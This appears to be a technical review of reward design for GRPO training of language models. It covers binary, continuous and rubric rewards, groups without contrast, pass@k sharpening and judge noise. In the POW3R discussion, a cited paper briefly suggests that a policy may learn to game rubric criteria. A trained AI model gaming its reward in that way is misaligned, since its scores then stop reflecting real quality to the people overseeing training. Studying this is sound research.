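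The last reward added a rubric. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), whether it keeps the important names (0.25), how specific it is (0.25) and whether it is a clean query (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The final reward is $aR_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)R_{\text{rubric}}$, where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the weighted score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The team tried $a=0.85$, $0.70$ and $0.55$.

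| Method | Contrast rate | Recall@3 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw question, no rewriting | – | 71.91 | 83.32 |
| Prompted rewriter, no training | – | 67.90 | 80.60 |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 67.96 | 80.82 |
| Stepped retrieval reward | 17.5% | 68.54 | 80.95 |
| Continuous retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.94 | 81.96 |
| Continuous reward plus rubric, $a=0.85$ | 44.6% | 74.00 | 83.94 |

The policy trained with the binary reward beat the prompted rewriter by 0.06 points on Recall@3, or about five questions out of 9,000. Both did worse than searching with the original question. The continuous retrieval reward raised the contrast rate more than sixfold and recovered the lost four points, but only the runs with the rubric beat the original question. The other two rubric weights gave 73.62 and 73.92, so the exact weight made little difference.

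Whether the binary reward left the policy where it started depends on which row of the table describes the base policy. Bansal and colleagues do not name the model behind the prompted rewriter. If it was the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the run ended where it began. But their description of the evaluation equates the untrained rewriter with the raw question. On that reading, the binary run's score fell by four points.

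The cause of the low contrast rate also differs from the one the paper emphasizes. Bansal and colleagues motivate their method with a hard prompt that the model passes one time in ten, but they report that 18.34% of groups failed on all eight rewrites under the binary reward. If this figure and the 6.5% contrast rate describe the same sample, the remaining groups, about 75%, passed on all eight, and most of the missing signal would come from questions that the rewriter already handled well enough to pass.

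The two figures also help resolve an inconsistency in the paper, which gives $k$ as 10 in the description of the experiments and as 3 in the diagram of the method. If 75.2% of groups passed every time and 6.5% were mixed, the average success rate must be between 76.0% and 80.8%. The prompted rewriter found the answer in the top ten for 80.60% of questions and in the top three for 67.90%. Only the top-ten rate falls within that range, which suggests that $k$ was 10, assuming that the prompted rewriter is the base policy and that the training questions are about as hard as the evaluation questions.

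With a cutoff of ten, the continuous retrieval reward could not have helped on the all-fail questions. When none of the ten passages contains the answer, $g$ is zero, and the product is zero however good the rewrite is. The whole rise in the contrast rate from 6.5% to 41.4% would then come from questions that the binary reward already scored as passes, not from the hard problems where partial credit is usually expected to help. On those passed questions, the continuous reward could still score a rewrite that put the answer first higher than one that put it ninth. The rubric can score failed rewrites differently, but adding it raised the contrast rate by only about three points.

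If the 6.5% contrast rate held throughout one pass over the training set, about 5,100 groups would have contributed to an update. Each training step used eight questions, so about 58% of steps would have had no contrast, leaving only the KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.1, a hundred times the value used in *DeepSeek-R1*. Such a large coefficient may partly explain why thousands of useful groups had so little effect, although the policies trained with the other rewards moved further under the same penalty.

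The comparison between binary and continuous rewards has a more serious flaw. Bansal and colleagues state that only the reward changed between runs, but their configuration table shows that the software replaced no-contrast groups with new ones only for the continuous rewards. They left replacement off for the binary reward because it would have hidden the stall they wanted to show. That is a reasonable way to demonstrate a stall, but the four-point gap then combines the effects of a finer reward and fuller batches.

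The contrast rates come from rewrites by the untrained policy, so they describe only the start of training. Each result also comes from a single run. The gain from adding the rubric is more convincing than the gain over the binary reward, because all the continuous rewards used replacement and three separate rubric runs each scored at least 1.68 points above the run without a rubric.

Two further checks support the rubric. Judges from two model families, neither involved in training, rated the final answers slightly higher in all the rubric runs, with the average score at a cutoff of three rising from 0.743 to about 0.755. Bansal and colleagues also trained policies with a cutoff of ten and tested them with a cutoff of three. Compared with policies trained at three, the rubric policies lost at most 0.42 points of recall, while the policy without the rubric lost 2.96. These results suggest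 that the rubric improved the queries in general, which the contrast rate does not measure.

### How much do all-fail prompts hold back performance?

*Train Less, Learn More* reports a correlation of −0.86 between all-fail prompts and performance. This is weak evidence that all-fail prompts lower performance, because a weaker policy fails more prompts. At each checkpoint, the paper divides the test scores of the two versions of GRPO by the higher one, so the leading version always gets exactly 1. The correlation therefore shows only that the lower-scoring version tended to have more all-fail prompts. Consecutive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the reported significance (p < 0.001) is probably overstated.

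The same paper contains a better test. Its method, AERO, samples extra answers to an all-fail prompt until one passes or the budget runs out, which raised the share of prompts with at least one pass by 26%. Accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of ordinary GRPO, while training compute fell by about 48%. If all-fail prompts were the main limit on performance, accuracy should have risen substantially. AERO also discards many answers, training on an average of 4.6 per prompt instead of 16, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra sampling. Still, the all-fail prompts in these runs seem to have wasted compute more than they limited accuracy.

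### Ending below the starting model

No-contrast groups can keep a policy where it is, but they can't easily explain a decline. Aphale and Liu report the clearest one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for different lengths of time, then trained each version for the same 400 steps of GRPO with a binary reward, groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows averages over three seeds on 40 test problems.

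| Passes over the fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

Every version ended below its starting point, and the version that scored best before GRPO scored worst after it. In one seed of that version, pass@1 fell from 0.187 to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200. Aphale and Liu calculate that 85% of groups would have no contrast at that point, and they describe the policy as effectively frozen.

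The 85% applies to the test problems. For training, Aphale and Liu selected different problems, which a version from the middle of the series sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The policy also changed during training, as its pass@10 rose from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

The order of events also suggests that the lack of contrast was more a result of the decline than its cause. At the starting success rate of 0.187, the no-contrast formula gives only 19% of groups. By step 50, pass@1 had more than halved, but the formula still gives only 49%. With no KL penalty, groups without contrast can't push the policy down, so the harmful updates must have come mainly from groups with contrast. One likely mechanism is a loss of variety. Longer fine-tuning had already narrowed the range of the model's outputs, and the entropy of its next-token predictions (a measure of how spread out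 the probabilities are) fell by another 78% during GRPO, compared with 37% in the version with the least fine-tuning.

Aphale and Liu also retrained the most heavily fine-tuned version with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over the whole vocabulary. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, where the formula gives a no-contrast share below 2%. Once GRPO began, its pass@10 never exceeded 0.214 at any evaluation. This was a single seed, but it shows that a policy can start with a high success rate and still collapse. Adding a small KL penalty did not help either, as the original version's peak pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461.

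Under the same procedure, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved slightly in all four versions. It started with both higher success rates and more varied outputs, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the improvement.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a decline followed by a stall on a more realistic task, SWE-bench, which gives a model a real issue from a software project on GitHub and asks for a code change that makes the project's tests pass. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 of these issues, with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. In the first run, the reward climbed, then the policy collapsed. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model ended up writing about four tokens at a time. Verma attributes the collapse to nearly every group failing completely and the model shifting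 to short, safe outputs. The all-fail groups can't have taught it to do this, for the same reason as in Aphale and Liu's runs, and the early rise in reward suggests that some groups contained both passes and failures.

Over the next five runs, Verma added a KL penalty, a method for slowing the loss of entropy, and extra rewards for intermediate activity. The sixth run was stable for 146 steps, but the policy learned nothing useful. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The extra rewards scored the length of the policy's output, the commands it ran and the code changes it produced, none of which requires fixing the bug. This graded reward removed the all-zero groups and gave the policy something to learn from, but the policy solved no more issues than before.

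Verma ranks the sparse reward as the most important cause, followed by the badly chosen extra rewards and then the limits of the model. The logs can't establish that ranking, because they come from one practitioner, with one run per configuration and several differences between the first run and the last. They do show that a run can make no progress at all even when its log is stable and its gradient is non-zero.

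### Sharpening is a different limit

The stalls above are easy to confuse with a well-known criticism of reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without teaching it new ones, an effect often called sharpening. They compared pass@k curves and found that the trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but the base model had overtaken it by 256 attempts.

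Sharpening is a criticism of successful runs. The trained model's pass@1 has risen, often by a lot, and the criticism is that its pass@k at large $k$ has not. In a stalled run, pass@1 doesn't rise, so Yue and colleagues' result can't explain why the model hasn't improved.

The result itself has turned out to be less general than it looked. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests whether the two curves really cross or only appear to. If $P$ is the base model's success probability on a random problem and $Q$ is the trained model's, the gap between the curves is

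$$D(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^k-(1-Q)^k\big]$$

A real crossover requires $D$ to be positive at some small $k$ and negative at some larger one. The estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each point can't establish a crossover. Yang tested the whole curve at once on nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues used. Only one model met the standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models.

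The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained version's, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%, and the crossover became statistically clear.

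Even with better testing, some trained models still fell behind their base model as the number of attempts grew. On 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind between 11 and about 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss at up to 128 attempts. Yang also trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and measured them at up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while versions trained by supervised fine-tuning remained ahead throughout.

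Yang traces the loss to a small group of problems. Training helped with hard problems on average, but the model stopped solving 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On most of the lost problems, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Even when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it failed on most of them.

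Under a binary reward, further training on one of these lost problems would produce only all-fail groups. A successful run can therefore leave a few problems in the state that the star-graph puzzles were in from the beginning. The 1,060 problems were not in the training set, so updates on other problems must have caused the losses.

Researchers still disagree about whether binary rewards can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *AGPO* (2026) accepts Yue and colleagues' account and proposes a training method that tries to preserve the base model's range. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems by difficulty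 can extend what a model is able to solve. It also cites work that found more favourable results with longer training, or with a measure that checks both the reasoning and the answer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) addresses this question most directly, identifying problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and showing that some became solvable during training. This alone is weak evidence, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

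A second experiment in the same paper avoids that difficulty by comparing pass@256 over whole benchmarks. Training only on problems with no passes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so the improvement must have come from later groups that included a pass. A problem whose attempts all fail at the start of training may therefore be among those most worth keeping, if training continues long enough to produce a pass.

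The star-graph experiment supports the same conclusion. The base policy found no path in the hard puzzles during an entire run, but a version trained on an equal mixture of medium and hard puzzles, using only a binary reward, solved about 85% of the hard ones. The puzzle is artificial, and the model learned from the medium puzzles exactly the search procedure it needed for the hard ones. Still, a rise from no observed successes to 85% is hard to describe as merely sharpening what the model could already do.

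## How does a rubric restore differences between answers, and when does it lose them again?

Easier puzzles gave the star-graph policy some passes to learn from. A rubric can help without changing the prompts, because it checks parts of each answer separately and can rank answers that all fail. This works only if the answers in a group score differently on at least one criterion and the scoring formula preserves that difference.

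### From criteria to verdicts

Experts or a language model can write the criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations used to test models. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science to write 7 to 20 criteria from each prompt's reference answer. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini-3-Pro to write 352,938 criteria for 50,248 questions about images, or about seven per question. Their judge receives the answer and the criterion but not the image, so each criterion has to spell out the expected content, as in "states the answer is 42" rather than "gives the correct answer".

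Badly written criteria reward the wrong thing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes how experts write rubrics for training, gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. To avoid this, the experts read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write criteria. They also split criteria into the smallest units that are still meaningful.

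*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge call for each criterion of each answer, and the judge returns a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 8.4 criteria on their image dataset, that comes to about 134 calls per prompt. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge also reads a source passage that the policy never sees, so it can check facts that the policy has to produce without it.

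### From verdicts to one number

GRPO needs a single reward per answer, and the same verdicts can produce very different rewards depending on how they are combined. The weighted sum used for the bicarbonate answers is $r_i=\sum_j w_j c_{ij}/\sum_j w_j$, where $c_{ij}$ is the 1-or-0 verdict on criterion $j$ of answer $i$ and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

A developer can also let the judge do the combining. It reads the whole rubric $R$ and gives the answer one grade $g$ from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1, for instance with

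$$r_i=\frac{g(x,y_i,R)-1}{9}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ the answer. This takes one call per answer and needs no hand-set weights, but nobody can see how much each criterion counted. The rubric does make such grades more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of several sizes to grade pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other deliberately altered. With the rubric in hand, every judge more often gave the approved answer the higher grade, and the smallest judges improved most.

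Some rubrics subtract points for bad content. If $e_{ik}$ is 1 when answer $i$ contains error $k$, and the error costs $v_k$ points, the reward is

$$r_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_{ij}-\sum_k v_k e_{ik}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Other rubrics give points for avoiding the error. One of the comparison methods in *RuACT* (2026) does this by reversing the verdict on every criterion with a negative weight. Both approaches give the same advantages under GRPO. Awarding $v_k(1-e_{ik})$ instead of subtracting $v_k e_{ik}$ adds the same $v_k$ to every answer's total, and the larger denominator rescales every reward by the same factor. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the mean and the factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The choice matters only if the algorithm skips that division, or if the software raises negative scores to 0 and so makes the worst answers tie.

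A veto is harsher than a penalty. In *V-Rubrics*, an answer that commits a confirmed pitfall loses its credit for the final answer and for every criterion it meets. Tian and colleagues state the rule in words, and it amounts to

$$r_i=\left[\alpha q_i+(1-\alpha)\frac{\sum_j w_j c_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right]\prod_k(1-e_{ik})$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The product is 0 as soon as there is one error.

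In the bicarbonate group, the three answers that recommended all 780 mEq had an advantage of +0.36 under the weighted sum. If prescribing the full dose without a warning triggered a veto, and the other six criteria kept their weights (with $\alpha=0$), those three answers would score 0 and their advantage would fall to −0.86. A veto can also erase differences, because if every answer in a group commits a pitfall, they all score 0.

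In the same notation, all-or-nothing scoring is $r_i=\prod_j c_{ij}$.

### Four answers that all fail

Suppose a user asks for a travel plan that covers three days, stays within a budget, includes only vegetarian meals, avoids stairs and leaves the last afternoon free. The rubric gives these five requirements equal weight, and the policy writes four plans.

| Plan | Three days | Budget | Vegetarian | No stairs | Free afternoon | All-or-nothing | Weighted score | Advantage |
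|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

All four plans miss at least one criterion, so all-or-nothing scoring gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and the policy learns nothing. The weighted scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.218. Plan A's advantage is therefore 0.25/0.218 = 1.15, and plan D's is −0.35/0.218 = −1.61. The update makes A more probable and D less probable, although no plan does what the user asked.

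Partial credit can greatly raise the contrast rate. Suppose a policy meets each of five criteria half the time, independently of the others. It meets all five in one answer out of 32, so under all-or-nothing scoring, 78% of groups of eight have no contrast because every answer gets the same score. Under the weighted sum, this happens in only 0.02% of groups.

In practice, verdicts on different criteria are correlated, because a good answer tends to meet many criteria and a poor one few. If every answer met either all the criteria or none, the two formulas would give identical rewards and partial credit would add nothing. Partial credit helps when answers fail in different ways or to different degrees.

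### A test on search agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured how many groups of equally scored answers a rubric can separate. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to search the web and answer questions that require facts from several sources. The base reward was −1 for a badly formatted response and otherwise F1, a measure of word overlap between the final answer and the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit, but all the answers in a group still score 0 if they are entirely wrong and 1 if they are fully correct.

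The rubric scores how the agent searches rather than its final answer. When a group contains both better and worse attempts, a language model compares them and drafts criteria that separate the two, such as how precisely the agent phrases its queries or when it stops searching. The system keeps a criterion only if its scores vary within the group and correlate with F1. It then merges the criteria it keeps into more general ones, reuses them for other questions, and drops any that stop distinguishing between attempts or stop correlating with correct answers.

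Two criteria are active at a time. For each, a judge compares selected pairs of attempts, and an attempt earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The system averages each attempt's scores, subtracts the group's mean and adds a tenth of the difference to the base reward. The table shows the share of all training groups with no contrast before and after this addition.

| Model | All no-contrast groups | All answers wrong | All answers correct |
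|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% → 30.4% | 14.7% → 6.0% | 26.9% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% → 23.4% | 14.3% → 5.6% | 23.5% → 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% → 32.5% | 14.3% → 6.6% | 30.1% → 23.9% |

The rubric produced differences in reward within 32% to 42% of the groups whose answers had all received the same score. It did so in 54% to 61% of the all-wrong groups, compared with 18% to 31% of the all-correct groups. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the criteria, which come mostly from contrasts between success and failure and so are less informative about attempts that all succeed.

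Both columns show the same groups scored in two ways, so differences between training runs cannot explain the change. Bansal and colleagues' query rewriter gained much less, about three points of contrast, when they added a rubric to a reward that was already continuous. A rubric can add more when the existing reward gives many answers exactly 0 or exactly 1.

A judge that has to compare two searches will often name a winner even when neither is better, so the resulting difference in reward is not necessarily useful. Requiring criteria to correlate with F1 gives some protection, but the system can check that correlation only in groups where F1 varies. In all-wrong groups, the method relies on the assumption that habits that lead to correct answers elsewhere are also worth reinforcing here.

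The trained agents' results indirectly support that assumption. Their average accuracy, as rated by a language model, was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher than that of agents trained on the base reward alone. Liu and colleagues also tried fixed rubrics written separately for each question, in the style of Gunjal and colleagues. These raised the smallest model's accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered the largest model's by 4.1, so accuracy depended on the content of the criteria as well as on having a graded score.

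### Criteria that every answer meets or misses

All four travel plans cover three days, and none leaves the last afternoon free. These two criteria have no effect on the advantages. Let $p_j$ be the share of the group that meets criterion $j$, $W$ the total weight and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage under the weighted sum is then

$$A_i=\frac{1}{W\sigma}\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-p_j)$$

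If every answer meets a criterion, $c_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1, and if every answer misses it, both are 0. The term is zero in either case, whatever the weight. The no-contrast problem therefore remains, but it now affects single criteria instead of whole prompts. *CompoWorld* (2026), a method for training agents, splits the policy gradient into one term per criterion in the same way and notes that the term is zero when every rollout fails the criterion.

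A large share of criteria receive the same verdict for every answer in a group. Tyagi and colleagues sampled answers from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts, some with images and some from HealthBench. All answers in a group met the same 17% to 26% of the criteria and missed another 20% to 33%. About half of the criteria with the highest weights received such uniform verdicts, so the importance experts assign to a criterion is a poor guide to whether the policy can currently learn from it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict throughout a group. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the datasets and models differ and the share also depends on group size.

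Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, shifts weight towards the criteria that currently split the group. For each criterion it computes $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, where $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass. This value is largest when half the answers pass and almost zero when all pass or all fail. POW3R divides it by the weighted average for the criterion's category, such as visual perception or truthfulness, moves the result halfway towards 1, and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5. After each pass over the training prompts, the factor applied to the criterion's weight moves a fifth of the way towards this new value. Every category keeps the same total weight, so the reweighting cannot make style matter more than truthfulness overall.

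On two datasets, with three base policies each, POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. The most similar baseline is a reward that balances the categories in the same way but doesn't adjust the weights within them. POW3R's rubric score was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than this baseline's for all six policies, with each result averaged over three runs.

The explanation for the gain is less convincing. Tyagi and colleagues emphasize that reweighting widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%, but GRPO divides by that spread, so widening it does nothing by itself. Deleting the two unanimous criteria from the travel rubric spreads the scores out to 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0 but leaves the advantages unchanged. Applying POW3R's factors in full to the five criteria (treated as one category) widens the spread by 24%, but the advantages move only from 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61 to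 1.16, 0.22, 0.22 and −1.60.

Reweighting can therefore help GRPO only by changing the relative weights of the criteria that split the group. POW3R does this most strongly between criteria in different categories. If only one of a category's four criteria splits the group, it gains weight from the other three, but in a category where all four split the group equally, none gains weight.

The timing of the gain is also puzzling. Every factor starts at 1, so POW3R's reward for a prompt equals the category-balanced reward until the prompt comes up a second time. The published configuration allows at most 32 prompts per step, so one pass through the 8,000 image prompts would take at least 250 steps. Yet in the run that Tyagi and colleagues examine most closely, POW3R had passed a validation score of 46% by step 83, while the category-balanced reward took until step 332 to reach that score. Either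 the runs repeated prompts much sooner than the configuration implies, or something other than the reweighting produced the early lead.

Other teams' results with POW3R are mixed. In Yazdani and colleagues' comparison, it beat ordinary GRPO with a weighted sum by 0.9 points on average across four datasets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies leaving out some criteria during training, tested the policies on data unlike their training data. POW3R's best checkpoint scored 31.0%, about the same as an ordinary rubric run at 31.2%. Its score fell with further training, and its overall score of 27.0% was the lowest of any run. The paper suggests that the criteria with the most varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to game.

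### Different verdicts with the same total

Plans B and C also show a limit of the weighted sum. B has stairs and C has meat, but both score 0.6, so the policy gets no information about which is better. POW3R would not separate them either. Two of the four plans meet each criterion on which B and C differ, so both criteria get the same factor.

Yazdani and colleagues developed Rubric Response Theory for such cases. It borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each answer has an unknown quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion is

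$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, with a mild pull towards 0:

$$r_i=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_j\Big(c_{ij}\log P_j(z)+(1-c_{ij})\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

A small network reads the prompt and the criterion's text and predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$. After each training step, the method adjusts the network to fit the latest verdicts.

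Suppose the five travel criteria have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, and that $a_j$ and $\sigma_z$ are all 1. Plan B then gets a reward of 0.31 and plan C gets 0.34. C ranks higher because it met a harder criterion and missed an easier one. The rewards of A and D are 0.94 and −0.94, so the advantages of B and C become 0.22 and 0.26, which breaks the tie by only 0.04.

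Under this formula, a criterion on which every answer gets the same verdict can also affect the advantages. The reward is no longer a sum, so such a criterion can shift the estimated quality of some answers more than others. Answers still tie if they all have the same verdict on every criterion.

How often the method breaks ties depends on the data. Among pairs of answers that met the same number of criteria, the normal curve separated 83.3% on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset. The more familiar logistic curve would separate none of these pairs when all criteria have the same discrimination. Ordinary weighted sums already break some ties when the weights are unequal. Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the method left 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than weighted sums did.

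Training Qwen3.5-4B with these rewards raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO with a weighted sum, and by 0.8 points over POW3R. The gain did not carry over to Qwen3.5-2B, where the method was 0.2 points behind ordinary GRPO, or to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it was 0.1 points ahead. Each result comes from one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs, so even the 1.7-point gain could be partly luck.

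Yazdani and colleagues used the same estimates to choose which criteria to judge, picking those likely to be most informative about the current answers. This cut judge requests by 49% on two datasets. The average score across all four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of that of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged.

The method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion. A rubric that asks for both brevity and full detail violates this assumption, because improving one may worsen the other. The estimated quality also ignores the weights that experts assigned, so a criterion that matters a great deal for safety has little influence on the reward if it reveals little about the answer's overall quality.

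### How normalization enlarges judge noise

Breaking ties is useful only if the differences are real. Suppose four answers score 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62. The 0.02 gap could come from one criterion worth 1 point out of 50. The mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three answers and +1.73 for the fourth. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore makes a full-sized update in both cases, although the first difference may be a judging error and the second separates a pass from three failures.

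Such slips are common enough to matter. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for each verdict three times, on average 1.27% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority. Scoring eight identical answers on eight criteria takes 64 verdicts. If stray verdicts were independent and equally likely on every answer and criterion, 56% of such groups would contain at least one. A single stray verdict in an answer's favour would give that answer an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Tyagi and colleagues used a cheaper judge, whose verdicts matched those of a more careful reference judge 91% to 94% of the time. Vaguely worded criteria make any judge less consistent.

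Random errors favour different answers in different groups, so over a long run they mostly slow learning by making updates noisier. Consistent errors are more harmful. For example, if a judge tends to pass longer answers, even a slight preference for length can set the direction of the update when the answers are otherwise equal.

Giving the rubric a small weight doesn't prevent this. *ARBOR* multiplies its rubric scores by 0.1 so they don't outweigh F1 in groups where F1 varies. When F1 is equal across a group, only the rubric scores vary, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Liu and colleagues therefore discard a criterion's scores in any group where they hardly vary. This removes many accidental differences, along with any real ones of the same size.

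Rubric Response Theory reduces some kinds of noise. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. At the highest corruption level tested, with errors confined to 30% of the criteria, the method's advantages matched the clean ones 3.0 to 7.0 points better than those from a plain count of criteria met. When errors were spread evenly over all criteria, the plain count did slightly better.

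A developer can also change the normalization. If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the answer that scored 0.62 has an advantage of only 0.015. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps rubric scores out of the group average and adds them as a separate term, so that rubric scoring errors do not distort the baseline for the other answers.

Tian and colleagues standardize each criterion separately, multiply the result by the criterion's share of the total weight, and add up the results without rescaling the sum. The criterion worth one point in 50 then contributes at most 0.02 × 1.73, or about 0.035, to the advantage of the one answer that meets it. This limits the effect of mistaken verdicts on a minor criterion, but also of real improvements on it, even when the answers are otherwise equal.

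## Does a rubric reward train a better model than a pass/fail reward?

More contrast between rewards gives the optimizer more information, but it does not guarantee a better model. A clean test would train the same base policy twice, with the same prompts, criteria and judge. One run would average the judge's verdicts and the other would multiply them, so the runs would differ only in whether they gave partial credit. Few experiments on open-ended tasks come close to this design. Most compare a model trained on a rubric reward with one trained on a judge's overall grade, which also gives partial credit, or with the model before training, which can show only that training helped.

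Bansal and colleagues' query-rewriting experiment includes a binary run, but the binary and rubric runs handled no-contrast groups differently. Their criteria also differed, because only the rubric scored the wording of the query.

When a program can check the final answer, designers often keep the pass/fail reward and add a rubric to it, as in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) combines rubric rewards with off-policy guidance, which uses material that the current policy did not generate. Even a large gain over a pass/fail run would not show that partial credit produced it, because the guidance could have done so.

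### Rubrics against an overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with each of several rewards. Two of them used no rubric: gpt-4o-mini graded each answer from 1 to 10, either unaided or by comparison with a reference answer. The other three used written criteria:

- a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the prompt's own rubric
- a single grade from 1 to 10, given by a judge that had read that rubric
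- a sum over four general criteria, such as factual accuracy and concision, that were the same for every prompt

No run used a pass/fail reward.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. The single grade informed by the rubric gave the best results overall. According to the abstract, it beat the unaided grade by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so if the comparison policy answered a third of the science questions correctly, 7% would be a little over two percentage points. The rubric-informed grade's advantage over the grade based on a reference answer was small.

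The best-performing reward and the rewards it outperformed are all grades from 1 to 10. They could all give partial credit in equally fine steps, so the rubric must have helped by specifying what the judge should look for. The result for the four general criteria supports this reading. Gunjal and colleagues found that these criteria, which also allowed partial credit, underperformed because they did not cover what each prompt required.

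Separate verdicts have a theoretical advantage over a single grade. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out that random judging errors partly cancel when a reward averages many verdicts. If every verdict has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the noise in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

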